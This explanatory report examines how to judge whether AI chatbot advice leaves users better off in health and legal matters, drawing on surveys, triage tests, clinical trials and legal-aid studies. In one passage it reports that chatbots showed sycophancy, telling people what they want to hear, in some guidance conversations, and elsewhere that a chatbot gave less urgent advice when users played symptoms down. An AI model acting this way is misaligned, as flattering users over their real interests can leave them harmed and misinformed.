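# Verifying that AI advice helps users in medicine, law and finance

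## What it means for advice to succeed

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer typed questions in ordinary language. About half of US adults used them in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). Some people ask them for advice, such as whether a symptom needs a doctor, how to answer a landlord, or which debt to pay off first. How often the advice leaves them better off is mostly unknown, partly because "better off" is hard to define and partly because hardly anyone is in a position to see whether they are.

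The most reliable figures on how many people use AI for advice are for health. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* and found that 34% used chatbots for at least one health purpose, 25% to work out the cause of symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, found similar figures in February and March, with 32% of adults using AI for health in the past year and 16% using it to help decide whether to seek care.

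In finance, Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports a Gallup survey in which three quarters of US adults had sought financial guidance in the past year. Of those, 18% had used AI tools, which is about one in seven of all US adults. Gallup surveyed 5,075 people aged 21 and over in March and April 2026, according to The Commercial Record's *Adults Using AI for Financial Help But Few Trust It* (2026). The best figure for law comes from Britain, where JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* covers 1,428 people who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years. Of these, 233 (16.3%) had asked a chatbot for help with the dispute.

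The companies' own numbers are much larger, and outsiders cannot check them. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 200 million a month bring questions about money. Those totals include much that is not advice in any strong sense, such as explaining a lab result. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counts only conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do. These made up about 6% of sampled chats, and of that group, 27% were about health and 11% about personal finance.

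### From question to outcome

Advice works through a series of steps: the user describes a situation, the system answers, the user understands the answer and acts on it, and the action has an outcome.

Suppose a 55-year-old man asks a chatbot about tightness in his chest. He may leave out that the pain reaches his jaw because he doesn't know it matters. The chatbot tells him to go to hospital at once. He may take that in, or he may read on to a list of harmless causes and decide he has heartburn. Then he has to choose whether to go, with a hospital bill to consider and a child asleep upstairs. If he goes, the doctors may find a heart attack and treat it, or they may find nothing. If he stays at home, he may or may not be having a heart attack, and no one will examine him to find out.

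Any step can fail even when the others succeed. If the man's description is incomplete, an answer that fits it perfectly may still be wrong for him. Even the right answer won't help him if he goes to bed instead of following it.

A chat transcript usually covers only the first two steps. Anthropic acknowledges as a limit of its own study that its researchers could not see how people acted afterwards, or whom they would have asked instead. JUSTICE also leaves for later work the question of whether people acted on what the chatbots told them. Surveys provide a little more information about what people did next. In KFF's poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports a figure directly relevant to the man with chest pain. In that survey, 14% of recent users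 said that, because of what the AI told them, they did not see a provider they otherwise would have seen. Some of them presumably avoided an unnecessary visit and others missed a necessary one, but the survey cannot distinguish between the two groups.

### Good answers, good decisions and good results

Advice can be judged in three separate ways. *Answer quality* is how good the reply is, as judged by an expert or against a rubric (a marking scheme). *Decision quality* is how good the user's choice was, given what could be known at the time. The *outcome* is what later happened to the user.

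Even the first of these depends on more than whether the reply is true. NYU's *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough* describes research on people whose abusers may control their phones or accounts. For them, a technically sound change of settings can alert the abuser or destroy evidence. The researchers propose that evaluators ask, "What happens if the user actually follows this advice?" That is a better question than whether the advice is accurate, but evaluators who don't know the user have to guess a lot about the user's life to answer it.

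Invented numbers can illustrate the gap between decisions and outcomes, and only their proportions matter. Suppose that of 1,000 people with the man's symptoms, 50 are having a heart attack. If all 50 stayed at home, 20 would die, and if they all went to hospital, 5 would die. Hospitals also do some harm, so suppose that one of the other 950 would die there from an unnecessary procedure.

| | Heart attack, survives | Heart attack, dies | No heart attack, survives | No heart attack, dies |
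|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 go to hospital | 45 | 5 | 949 | 1 |
| All 1,000 stay at home | 30 | 20 | 950 | 0 |

Out of 1,000 people, six die if everyone goes and 20 die if everyone stays at home, so going is the better decision for anyone who values his life well above a lost night and a bill. But 99.4% of people survive if they go and 98% survive if they stay, so someone who learns only that the man survived learns almost nothing about whether he chose well.

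The quality of a decision also depends on the information available. If the man had strained a chest muscle that morning, the chance of a heart attack might be 2 in 1,000 instead of 50 in 1,000. On the same assumptions, staying at home would then be slightly safer, because the small risk from needless procedures would outweigh the benefit of treatment. So a chatbot that never asks what he did that morning may give an answer that suits most people who type the same words, but not him.

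Medical researchers drew these distinctions long before chatbots existed. In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966), the physician Avedis Donabedian divided the evidence about care into three kinds. *Structure* is the setting for care, including the equipment and the staff's qualifications. *Process* is what the carers do, including the questions they ask, the tests they order and the treatment they give. *Outcome* is what happens to the patient, such as recovery or survival. For a chatbot, structure would include the underlying model and any medical records it can read, and process would include whether it asked about the man's jaw.

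Donabedian regarded outcomes as the final test of care, but he recognized that they depend on much besides the care and that some take years to appear. An assessor can check straight away whether someone took the right steps, but such a process measure is useful only if those steps tend to lead to better outcomes. Answer quality is a process measure. For a doctor's prescription, decades of trials may support the link between step and outcome. For a chatbot's reply, the outcome also depends on what a layperson does with it alone at home, which trials of the drug or procedure do not test.

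### Why users' verdicts are weak evidence

The easiest way to find out whether advice helped would be to ask the people who received it, and nearly all of them rate it favorably. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 95% of those who used chatbots for health called the information at least somewhat helpful. In KFF's poll, 92% of those who had asked about physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the responses, though only 19% were very satisfied.

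Economists have a reason to discount such answers. Buyers can judge some qualities before paying, such as the colour of a coat, and others only through use, such as the taste of a tinned fish. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the *credence good*, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it, or can judge only at great expense. One of the paper's examples was the removal of an appendix. A patient feels the same afterwards whether the appendix was healthy or diseased.

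Much advice in medicine, law and finance is of this kind. Suppose a chatbot had told all 1,000 people in the table to stay at home. The next morning, 980 of them would be relieved and have no hospital bill, and the 20 who had died could not be surveyed. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would have prevented 14 deaths on balance, but 949 people would have waited overnight to learn that they had not had a heart attack. It is quite possible that users would rate the first chatbot higher, even though its advice was worse.

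Users' reports are still useful. Users can tell whether an answer was clear and came in time, and they are often wary. In West Health's survey, only 4% of recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of what the AI told them, and 11% said it had recommended something they believed was unsafe. But these users, too, may be unable to judge whether the advice was safe. In a later poll, in June 2026, KFF found that most people who use AI or social media for health information feel confident that they can tell true from false, and that few check the information with a doctor or another source.

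The usual remedy for a credence good is a second opinion, and chatbots now provide some of these. Several people in JUSTICE's study already had a lawyer and used a chatbot to check on them. One was unimpressed that a solicitor had used Google Maps to verify a building's height. Asking a chatbot for a second opinion is sensible, but the client still has no good way to judge the chatbot's answer.

### User success and its disputed terms

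*User success* is a better test of advice than the user's opinion or the outcome alone. Advice meets this test if the user ends up better off, by the goals they would endorse on reflection, than they would have been without the system. People can reasonably disagree about every part of this definition.

The first possible disagreement is about whose goals count. The man with chest pain may mainly want to hear that it is heartburn. The words "on reflection" mean that his wish to be alive in a week takes priority. Anthropic's researchers drew the same distinction when they measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear at the cost of their longer-term interests. They found it in 9% of guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. But somebody has to decide what the user would endorse, and a developer who does so may overrule an adult who knows his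 own mind. A man of 90 who has decided against any more hospital treatment is not making a mistake. In finance, too, the obvious measures of success can be wrong. In a survey that Kemp reports, income and net worth did not fully explain who felt that their finances supported the life they wanted.

The definition also leaves out effects on anyone but the user. Advice that helps a tenant may hurt a landlord, and 950 people without heart attacks lengthen the wait for other patients in an emergency department. Those effects matter for policy, but they seem better treated as a separate question, because an adviser who quietly trades the client's interests against other people's is no longer doing what the client asked for.

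Whether advice appears to succeed also depends on when its effects are measured. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked with it about hobbies. About 75% of those who got advice later said they had followed it. The advice lowered well-being for a time, but two to three weeks later the two groups did not differ. A researcher who stopped measuring on the first day would have concluded that the advice was harmful. Three weeks is still far too short to judge advice about a pension, and probably advice about many illnesses.

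The trial also raises the last dispute, which is over what AI advice should be compared with. Its control group had idle conversations with the same chatbot, so the result cannot show how people would have fared with a doctor, or with nobody to consult. People's real alternatives vary widely. About one in five people who used AI for health told KFF that being unable to afford a provider was a major reason for turning to it. In JUSTICE's sample, however, only 6% of chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone, and chatbot users drew on an average of 3.7 sources.

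The definition compares the outcome with the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened to the same person without the advice. This comparison can make the measured benefit much smaller. In the example of 1,000 people with chest pain, if the chatbot tells all of them to go to hospital, 600 would have gone anyway, 200 go because of the advice and 200 ignore it, then the advice prevents about three deaths (200 × 14/1,000, if the 200 are typical). The chatbot's answer is as good as it was when the number of deaths prevented was 14. Whether a chatbot matches a good doctor is also a fair question, but it has little relevance to someone who was never going to see one.

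### Helping people on average and helping one person

Suppose the man goes to hospital, the doctors treat a heart attack, and he lives. The advice may well not have saved him. In the table, 45 people with heart attacks survive in hospital, and 30 would have survived at home. If those 30 are among the 45, a given survivor has a one in three chance of having been saved by the trip. His medical record doesn't show whether he is one of the 15 who would have died at home. He may also have been about to call an ambulance anyway when he picked up his phone.

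Verifying that a system helps *on average* is easier. It takes enough people, a fair comparison group and time, but doesn't require identifying which individuals benefited. A developer deciding whether to release a health chatbot can reasonably work from an average. But a good average can include people whom the advice harmed. One person in the table had no heart attack, went to hospital as advised, and died there. The advice prevented 15 deaths among everyone else, but his family can't tell from that whether it helped him.

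Occasionally a single case is enough to tell whether advice helped. If a tenant had never heard of the deadline for answering an eviction claim, learned of it from a chatbot on the last afternoon and filed the form that day, we can be fairly confident that the tenant would otherwise have missed it. This judgment requires being almost certain what would have happened without the advice, and we seldom are when the advice concerns chest pain or a share portfolio.

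## Defining success in medical advice

Doctors and researchers measure success in medicine in several ways, which differ mainly in how long the results take. They can tell the same night whether a chatbot sent a man with chest pain to the right place for care. His diagnosis may take days, and they can count the healthy years he gained only after he dies.

### What researchers can count

*Triage* is deciding how soon someone needs care, and where. To score it, researchers write out cases, and clinicians decide in advance how urgent each one is, from staying at home to going to the emergency department at once. A chatbot under-triages a case if it recommends less urgent care than the clinicians chose, and over-triages it if it recommends more. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) numbered four levels of urgency and subtracted the right level from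 the chatbot's. Opposite errors can cancel out in the average of those differences, such as telling a suicidal patient to wait and sending a healthy one to hospital, so the paper also reported the size of the errors regardless of direction. The chatbots' confidence was high in all 23 emergencies they under-triaged, so it was no guide to whether they were right. Researchers can score triage as soon as the chatbot has replied, before the patient has done anything.

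*Diagnostic accuracy* is whether the chatbot named the condition that doctors settled on days or weeks later. It is easy to overvalue. If a chatbot tells a patient that he may have a blood clot in his lung and should go to hospital, the advice may save his life even if the diagnosis is wrong. Naming the right virus seldom changes how anyone treats a cold. Accuracy also depends on how many guesses the scorer allows.

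*Symptom scales* turn a patient's complaints into a number. On the PHQ-9, a common questionnaire for depression, patients rate how often nine problems have bothered them in the past two weeks, which gives a total from 0 to 27. Researchers compare totals before treatment and some weeks after. People tend to look for help when they feel worst, so many would have improved anyway. A fall in the score therefore means little without a comparison group. The scales are also no use for conditions such as high blood pressure, which can do years of damage before the patient feels anything.

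Some patients care less about their symptoms than about whether they can climb stairs, dress themselves or go back to work. Patients can report this directly in questionnaires on *function*, usually over months. Their answers depend on what they have come to expect, so someone who has used a wheelchair for ten years may report fewer difficulties than someone with a newly stiff knee.

Hospital records show admissions and deaths without anyone rating the outcome, but admissions are ambiguous. An admission is a success for the man with the heart attack, but it may be a failure for a woman with diabetes who would have stayed well if a chatbot had told her to check her blood sugar a week earlier. Deaths are unambiguous but rare. In the earlier chest-pain example, the advice prevented about three deaths among 1,000 people. A trial would need roughly 20,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance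 of detecting that effect, and most health questions are much less dangerous than chest pain.

The *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY, combines length and quality of life. Each year of life is multiplied by a weight, from 0 for being dead to 1 for full health, so ten years at 0.7 are worth seven QALYs. Health economists mostly take the weights from surveys in which members of the public say how bad they think various states of health would be. QALYs make it possible to compare a hip replacement with a cancer drug, which is hard with the other measures. But a chatbot trial would be too short to measure effects over a lifetime, so the QALYs would have to come from a model that projects short-term results forward. The model's assumptions would probably matter as much as the data.

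### Missed emergencies and needless visits

Goals can conflict even within triage. Suppose two chatbots each advise 1,000 people, of whom 50 have an emergency. The numbers are again invented, and the last two columns give the total harm, counting one needless visit as one unit.

| | Emergencies missed | Needless visits | Harm if a miss is as bad as 100 visits | Harm if a miss is as bad as 20 visits |
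|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious chatbot | 2 | 400 | 600 | 440 |
| Selective chatbot | 10 | 100 | 1,100 | 300 |

The cautious chatbot is better than the selective one if a missed emergency is worse than 37.5 needless visits, so it does better on the heavier weight and worse on the lighter. Testing the chatbots more thoroughly won't settle which weight is right. In the chest-pain example, staying at home with a heart attack raised the risk of death by 30 percentage points and a needless visit raised it by about 0.1, so if only deaths matter, one missed heart attack was as bad as 285 needless visits. Counting bills, lost nights and longer waits for other patients lowers that figure, and it would be lower still for conditions that a day's delay makes only slightly worse.

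Real models differ in the same way. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 of them on medical cases in which the patient reveals more at each stage. It scored only what each reply told the patient to do next: give more information, look after themselves, see a doctor, or get urgent care. HealthBench, OpenAI's test, instead grades whole replies against doctors' rubrics. With a brief instruction to be safe and practical, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend care at 5.5% of the stages where the patient needed it, and recommended care at 56.9% of the stages where the patient needed none or the model should have asked a question first. For Gemini Pro, the figures were 63.7% and 14.6%.

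Which model is better depends partly on how many of its users need care. More than half of the stages in the test called for care, and on that mix GPT-5.5 is better unless a needless visit is a good deal worse than a missed case. But suppose that only 50 in 1,000 users needed care and the error rates stayed the same. GPT-5.5 would miss 3 of the 50 and send 541 other people to a doctor, while Gemini Pro would miss 32 and send 139. GPT-5.5 would then be better only if a missed case were at least 14 times as bad as a needless visit. The error rates are rough, because Hua and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to rewrite the cases and classify the replies, and their limit on length may have hurt wordier models.

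A chatbot can sometimes avoid the trade-off by asking a question, since better information reduces both kinds of error. When asking was the right step, the models did so only 33.5% of the time, even with the brief instruction, and most often recommended a non-urgent visit instead.

### When the patient wants comfort or independence

Which care is best for a patient can depend on whose values are used to judge it, even when the medical facts are the same. Suppose a woman of 84 with advanced heart failure wants to stay in her own home. Hospital treatment followed by a nursing home would give her two more years, and care at home would give her one. Hospital is better for survival. It is also better in QALYs if the public weights life in the nursing home at 0.4 and life at home at 0.7, because two years at 0.4 are worth 0.8 and one year at 0.7 is worth 0.7. But if she would weight life in the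 nursing home at 0.2, those two years are worth only 0.4, and staying at home is better.

Her goal also changes what counts as correct triage. If she becomes breathless one night, the correct answer in most answer keys would be the emergency department, but she may want a nurse to come with something to ease her breathing. A test with one correct answer per case can't account for this difference in goals. For her, an admission would be a failure, and so might an extra month of life on a ward. Better measures would be how breathless she felt, how many days she spent at home, and whether she could still wash and dress.

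A chatbot can't infer an 84-year-old patient's goal from her age. Many people that age want every available treatment, and a chatbot that assumed otherwise would let some of them die of easily treatable conditions. It has to ask, but what she wants when she is frightened at three in the morning may differ from what she wanted months earlier. If she has written down her wishes or discussed them with her doctor, that is better evidence than one typed answer.

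### The test of ChatGPT Health

The most widely reported test of AI triage is of ChatGPT Health, a service OpenAI launched in January 2026 that lets users upload their medical records. Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* in *Nature Medicine* (2026). They wrote 60 vignettes, or short written cases, from 21 areas of medicine. The vignettes came in 30 pairs, in which one version gave only symptoms and history and the other added measurements such as blood results. Each vignette had 16 variants, for a total of 960 responses. The variants changed the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as lack of transport, and whether anyone played down the symptoms.

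ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of the clear emergencies and over-triaged 64.8% of the cases that called for staying at home, according to the summary by Hua and colleagues. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* gives failure rates of 48% and 35%. These are the other figures subtracted from 100 and rounded, so the article probably printed success rates as failure rates. The article also reports that ChatGPT Health tended to give less urgent advice when the user, or a friend or relative, minimized the symptoms, while race and gender made little difference.

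*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the released data and found that the 51.6% represents 33 of 64 responses, all to variants of four vignettes. The vignettes cover only two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people short of insulin. ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32, and neither figure is a good guide to how it would handle other emergencies.

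The test also differs from ordinary use. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, rely only on the information in the message, and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the standard version of each vignette to six other models and varied the format. The models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes 17% of the time in the original format. On versions in a patient's own words, they under-triaged 21% of the time when they had to answer with a single letter and 50% when they could answer freely. The free answers counted as under-triage typically told the patient to be seen that day, or to go to the emergency department if a blood-sugar reading was high. The AI models that classified the answers had to put each into one of the four categories, and they chose "within 24–48 hours". The doctor who audited a sample of the answers did not think the asthma cases clearly required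 the emergency department.

All this weakens the headline figure, but it does not show that the advice from ChatGPT Health, which the researchers could not test themselves, was sound. On the standard asthma case with measurements, in the original format, all six other models recommended the emergency department every time, while ChatGPT Health had recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

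Vignettes work best for comparisons, because a researcher can change one detail and keep the rest the same. This makes the result about played-down symptoms more convincing than either of the overall error rates. Vignettes also let researchers test rare emergencies without endangering anyone. But whoever writes a vignette has already done much of the triage by deciding what matters and stating it precisely. Few people having an asthma attack report exactly how many times they have used their inhaler. Vignettes also leave out the user, who might misread or ignore the answer, a step that researchers at Oxford studied with members of the public. Because the researchers choose the cases, an error rate on vignettes can't be converted into a share of real users who get bad advice. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji says the decisive test is how these systems perform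 in real-world triage, where he thinks human clinicians still do better.

### Studies of real patients

Studies of real patients have defined success quite differently. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot from Google, at a primary care clinic in Boston. A hundred patients with urgent appointments chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand, while a doctor watched by video call, ready to step in. There was no comparison group. One main measure of success was whether the conversations were safe, and the doctors never had to stop one. This is only partly reassuring, because zero stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. Clinic staff had also already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, so the study did not test whether AMIE would recognise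 an emergency.

Brodeur and colleagues also measured diagnostic accuracy. Eight weeks after each visit, three doctors read the patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. Among the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE had ranked that diagnosis first for 56%, in its top three for 75%, and in its top seven for 90%. No test had confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the patients, so the three doctors often relied on the judgment of the clinician who saw the patient. The clinicians had received AMIE's list before the visits, which may explain some of the agreement. In a separate blind comparison, physicians rated AMIE and the clinicians about equally on their diagnoses and the safety of their treatment plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value. The researchers did not measure whether any patient recovered sooner.

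*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger randomised trial in 11 Chinese provinces, with results from 2,113 people. Everyone used the chatbot, but a randomly assigned half first had access to short videos on how to talk to it. There was no usual-care group because doctors were in short supply and reluctant to record consultations. The main endpoint was patients' awareness of their own health needs, which trained assessors rated from the transcripts without knowing which group each patient was in. The video group averaged 2.95 out of 5 and the other group 2.34.

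This is evidence that the videos worked, if success means only understanding. The video group also had longer conversations, which may have given the assessors more signs of awareness to find. The two groups rated their own awareness almost equally (3.79 and 3.72), so the patients did not notice in themselves what the assessors saw. Li and colleagues also had doctors compare the chatbot with ordinary care. The doctors rated its diagnoses at 4.13 in the video group, against 2.86 for consultations recorded at local clinics. But the recordings came from other patients, who had not been randomly assigned to the clinics. In 39% of those consultations the clinician also did a physical examination, which a transcript captures poorly.

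Of these studies, only the trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, measured whether people got better. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, *NEJM AI*, 2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waiting list. Therabot's users received daily prompts to use it during the first four weeks and could keep using it for another four. Their symptoms improved significantly more than the waiting-list group's at both four and eight weeks, for all three conditions.

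A waiting list is a fair comparison for the many people who would otherwise get no help. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) quotes Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers, as saying that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. But people may report feeling better just because they know they are getting treatment, and comparing them with a waiting list can't rule this out. Staff also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate responses, some of which gave medical advice. The patients who improved used Therabot under staff supervision, which people using a chatbot at home usually don't have.

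## Defining success in legal advice

Winning is a poor measure of legal advice, even though court records make it easier to observe than most medical outcomes. Many people who think of suing have weak cases, and the best advice for them is to let the matter drop. Suppose 100 people each have a 10% chance of winning $10,000, and suing costs each of them $3,000. If they all sue on a chatbot's advice, about ten will win, and the group will spend $300,000 to recover about $100,000. Following advice not to sue would leave the group about $200,000 better off, with no wins.

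Most lawsuits end before a judge decides who is right, often in a settlement. Whether a settlement was good depends on what would have happened at trial, which nobody finds out.

In a legal dispute, one side's victory is usually the other's defeat. If a landlord and a tenant both take advice from the same chatbot, one of them will lose however good the advice is, and across all such disputes the chatbot's users will win exactly half the time. Better advice could still leave both sides better off, for instance by getting them to settle sooner and spend less on the dispute, but the win rate wouldn't reflect that.

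### One eviction and six measures

Suppose a tenant in Los Angeles owes $6,000 in rent and her landlord sues to evict her. Her heating has been broken all winter and he has ignored her complaints, which gives her a defence with a 30% chance of success. If it succeeds, the judge halves her debt and lets her stay. If it fails, she has to leave and owes the $6,000 plus $1,000 for the landlord's costs.

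One chatbot advises her to file a formal response and go to trial. Another advises her to offer to move out within two months if the landlord drops the case and forgives the debt. Suppose he would accept, and they would sign the agreement before her response was due. The figures are invented and leave out later rent and the cost of moving.

| | Go to trial | Make the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids losing by default | Yes | Yes |
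| Files a response by the deadline | Yes | No, because the case is over |
| Keeps her home | 30% chance | No |
| Average cost to her | $5,800 | $0 |
| Knowingly uses or gives up her defence | Yes | Only if she knew about it |
| Gets a hearing | Yes | No |

Going to trial is better for keeping the home and getting a hearing, and the deal is better for her finances. It is up to her which matters more. Going to trial costs her $5,800 more on average for a 30% chance of staying, so it makes sense only if she would pay about $19,300 to keep this home. She might if her children go to school nearby, but paying that much would not make sense if she was planning to move in with her sister in the spring. An eviction judgment could also make it harder for her to rent her next home, which is another reason to take the deal.

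Both chatbots save her from a *default judgment*, in which the court rules for the landlord because the tenant never responded. In Los Angeles County in 2023, more than half of tenants facing eviction filed no response and about a third of cases ended in default, according to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026). Stanford Law School points out that some tenants don't know about the lawsuit until the sheriff tells them they are about to lose their home. Defaults are easy to count and appear in court records fairly quickly. But avoiding a default doesn't win the case, and this tenant would still have a 70% chance of losing at trial.

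Meeting the deadline is a process measure. It is usually sensible, because a late response can lose a good case, but here it counts the deal as a failure only because she no longer needed to respond.

Money is also easy to count, and legal aid organisations use it to justify their budgets. According to a summary in LegalAidResearch, an online library of legal aid studies, the Massachusetts Legal Assistance Corporation credited its grantees with winning about $25.5 million in income and savings for clients and the state in one year. We can't tell from such a total alone how much of the money the clients would have got without help.

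The last two measures in the table are harder to observe. The tenant chose to give up the heating defence only if the second chatbot told her about it before she signed. Otherwise, she didn't know she had it. The deal would be the same either way, so a researcher would have to read the chat or interview her to find out. A hearing leaves a record, but the record doesn't show whether the judge listened. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) argues that being heard has a value of its own, even for people who lose. Both the landlord and the tenant can have that benefit.

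### Trials of human legal help

Stanford University reports that nearly 92% of landlords in Los Angeles eviction cases had lawyers in 2023, compared with only about 14% of tenants. Researchers have tested whether legal help improves outcomes, such as whether tenants keep their homes, by offering help at random and comparing how the cases ended, and the results are mixed.

In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) studied 207 people who wanted help with appeals over unemployment benefits. Some, chosen at random, received an offer of representation from the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a clinic run by law students under faculty supervision. Of those offered representation, 76% won their appeals, compared with 72% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The offers also delayed decisions by about two weeks on average.

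The null result does not show that representation makes no difference. The trial measured the effect of an offer of representation from one good clinic (the intention-to-treat effect), and many people without an offer found someone else to represent them. Most people without an offer were also winning already, which left limited room for improvement. The trial included only 207 people, and on a rough calculation its results are compatible with anything from an 8-point fall in the success rate to a 16-point rise. It makes a very large benefit unlikely, but it can't rule out one that most claimants would want. Greiner and Pattanayak warned against generalising either too much or too little from it.

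*Iatrogenic Legal Assistance* (2011), an early commentary whose title borrows the medical term for harm from treatment, went further and took the trial as evidence that the offers hurt claimants. The offers did delay decisions, but how much that mattered depends on the claimant. If the four-point difference in win rates were genuine and winning brought 20 weeks of benefits, an offer would gain a claimant 0.8 weeks of benefits on average and delay the decision by two weeks. Someone with savings would probably accept that trade, but someone about to miss the rent might not.

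The eviction trials instead tested whether tenants do better with a lawyer for the whole case than with limited help. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2013), in *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance*, ran one of them in a Massachusetts District Court. The comparison group got help filling in forms but no offer of full representation. About two thirds of the tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one third of the others. Tenants with the offer also gained the equivalent of 9.4 months' rent on average, in payments or forgiven debt, compared with 1.9 months' rent for the others. The trial covered 129 cases, according to J-PAL's *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance in a District Court*.

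The other trial, in a Massachusetts Housing Court, tested the offer of a full-time lawyer. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) found no statistically significant effect on whether tenants kept their homes or on financial outcomes. Tenants in the comparison group could use a "lawyer for the day" programme, which offered a lawyer's help on the day of the hearing. The sample was 184 cases, according to J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States*.

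The trial doesn't show whether lawyers help tenants in a Housing Court, because nobody was randomly assigned to have no help at all. The lawyers for the day may have achieved most of what a full-time lawyer would have, or neither kind of help may have achieved much.

The trial was also too small to detect a moderate effect. With 184 cases split evenly, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 20 percentage points in how many tenants keep their homes. It would easily miss a difference of 10 points, even though that would mean one more tenant in ten avoided eviction. But it would almost certainly have detected a difference as large as the one in the District Court, so the two sites probably did differ.

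In the slides *Randomized Evaluation*, Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy suggest possible reasons, such as how the lawyers found their clients, which cases they accepted and how they litigated. Two sites are too few to tell which of these mattered. John Pollock, whose comparison of three such studies is listed by LegalAidResearch, also cautions that much remains to be learned.

A chatbot's help is more like the limited kind, because it can explain a form and draft a response but can't represent a tenant in court or negotiate with the landlord's lawyer. In the District Court, tenants with help of that kind did much worse than those offered a lawyer. In a Californian study that was not randomised, help with drafting a response had no measurable effect on how eviction cases ended, according to LegalAidResearch. These results are a reason to doubt that better documents alone will keep many people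 in their homes. But they are weak evidence about chatbots, because a tenant can go back to a chatbot with new questions every day until the trial.

### What is known about AI legal help

The evidence on AI legal help is much weaker. Most of it is about the quality of answers or of professionals' work, and the studies that look at how cases ended can't show whether AI affected the outcome.

The most common tests of AI legal advice check whether its answers are correct. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites work by Magesh and colleagues, who found that leading AI tools for legal research made errors in 17% to 33% of their answers. The tools have changed since that test, and they are meant for lawyers, who are supposed to check the results. Courts have also begun to offer chatbots to the public. Nevada's courts launched one to direct people without lawyers to reliable information,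 and commissioned an audit report on it. In a Duke Law article about this work (2026), Porcaro warns that people bring "messy stories" with facts missing, and that a chatbot may then give them wrong information. Someone who acts on it could lose legal rights. An audit can find wrong answers before that happens, but it doesn't measure how many people acted on them.

Other tests measure the work of professionals who use AI, or work that AI might do for them. Nava, a company that builds software for public services, describes a randomised trial of whether seeing AI-generated responses made 125 caseworkers more accurate when answering clients' questions about government programmes. The clients were hypothetical, so the trial could not measure whether the answers left anyone better or worse off.

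Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports on a test that Harvey, a legal AI company, ran on AI-written briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A reader who only checked the citations would miss both mistakes. Hicks thinks that catching them takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

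Legal aid offices are using chatbots, but no one has settled how to judge them. Lone Star Legal Aid, which runs three, lists "How do we know whether it works?" among the questions it faces.

### What happened to AI-assisted lawsuits

Cohen-Sasson examined how real cases ended but did not know who had used AI. Across about 2.8 million federal civil filings, the share by plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% afterwards. Cohen-Sasson scored 12,842 complaints for signs of AI writing, such as even sentence lengths and words that chatbots overuse, and flagged those that AI had probably helped to write. Among cases that began after ChatGPT's release and had already ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. These figures exclude complaints on standard court forms, where signs of AI are harder to detect.

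The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words against 4.4 in the others, but that doesn't seem to have helped. In Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, a judge in Washington state described a filing, apparently written by a chatbot, that stated the law accurately but had nothing to do with the case. A grader who saw only the filing might have scored it highly.

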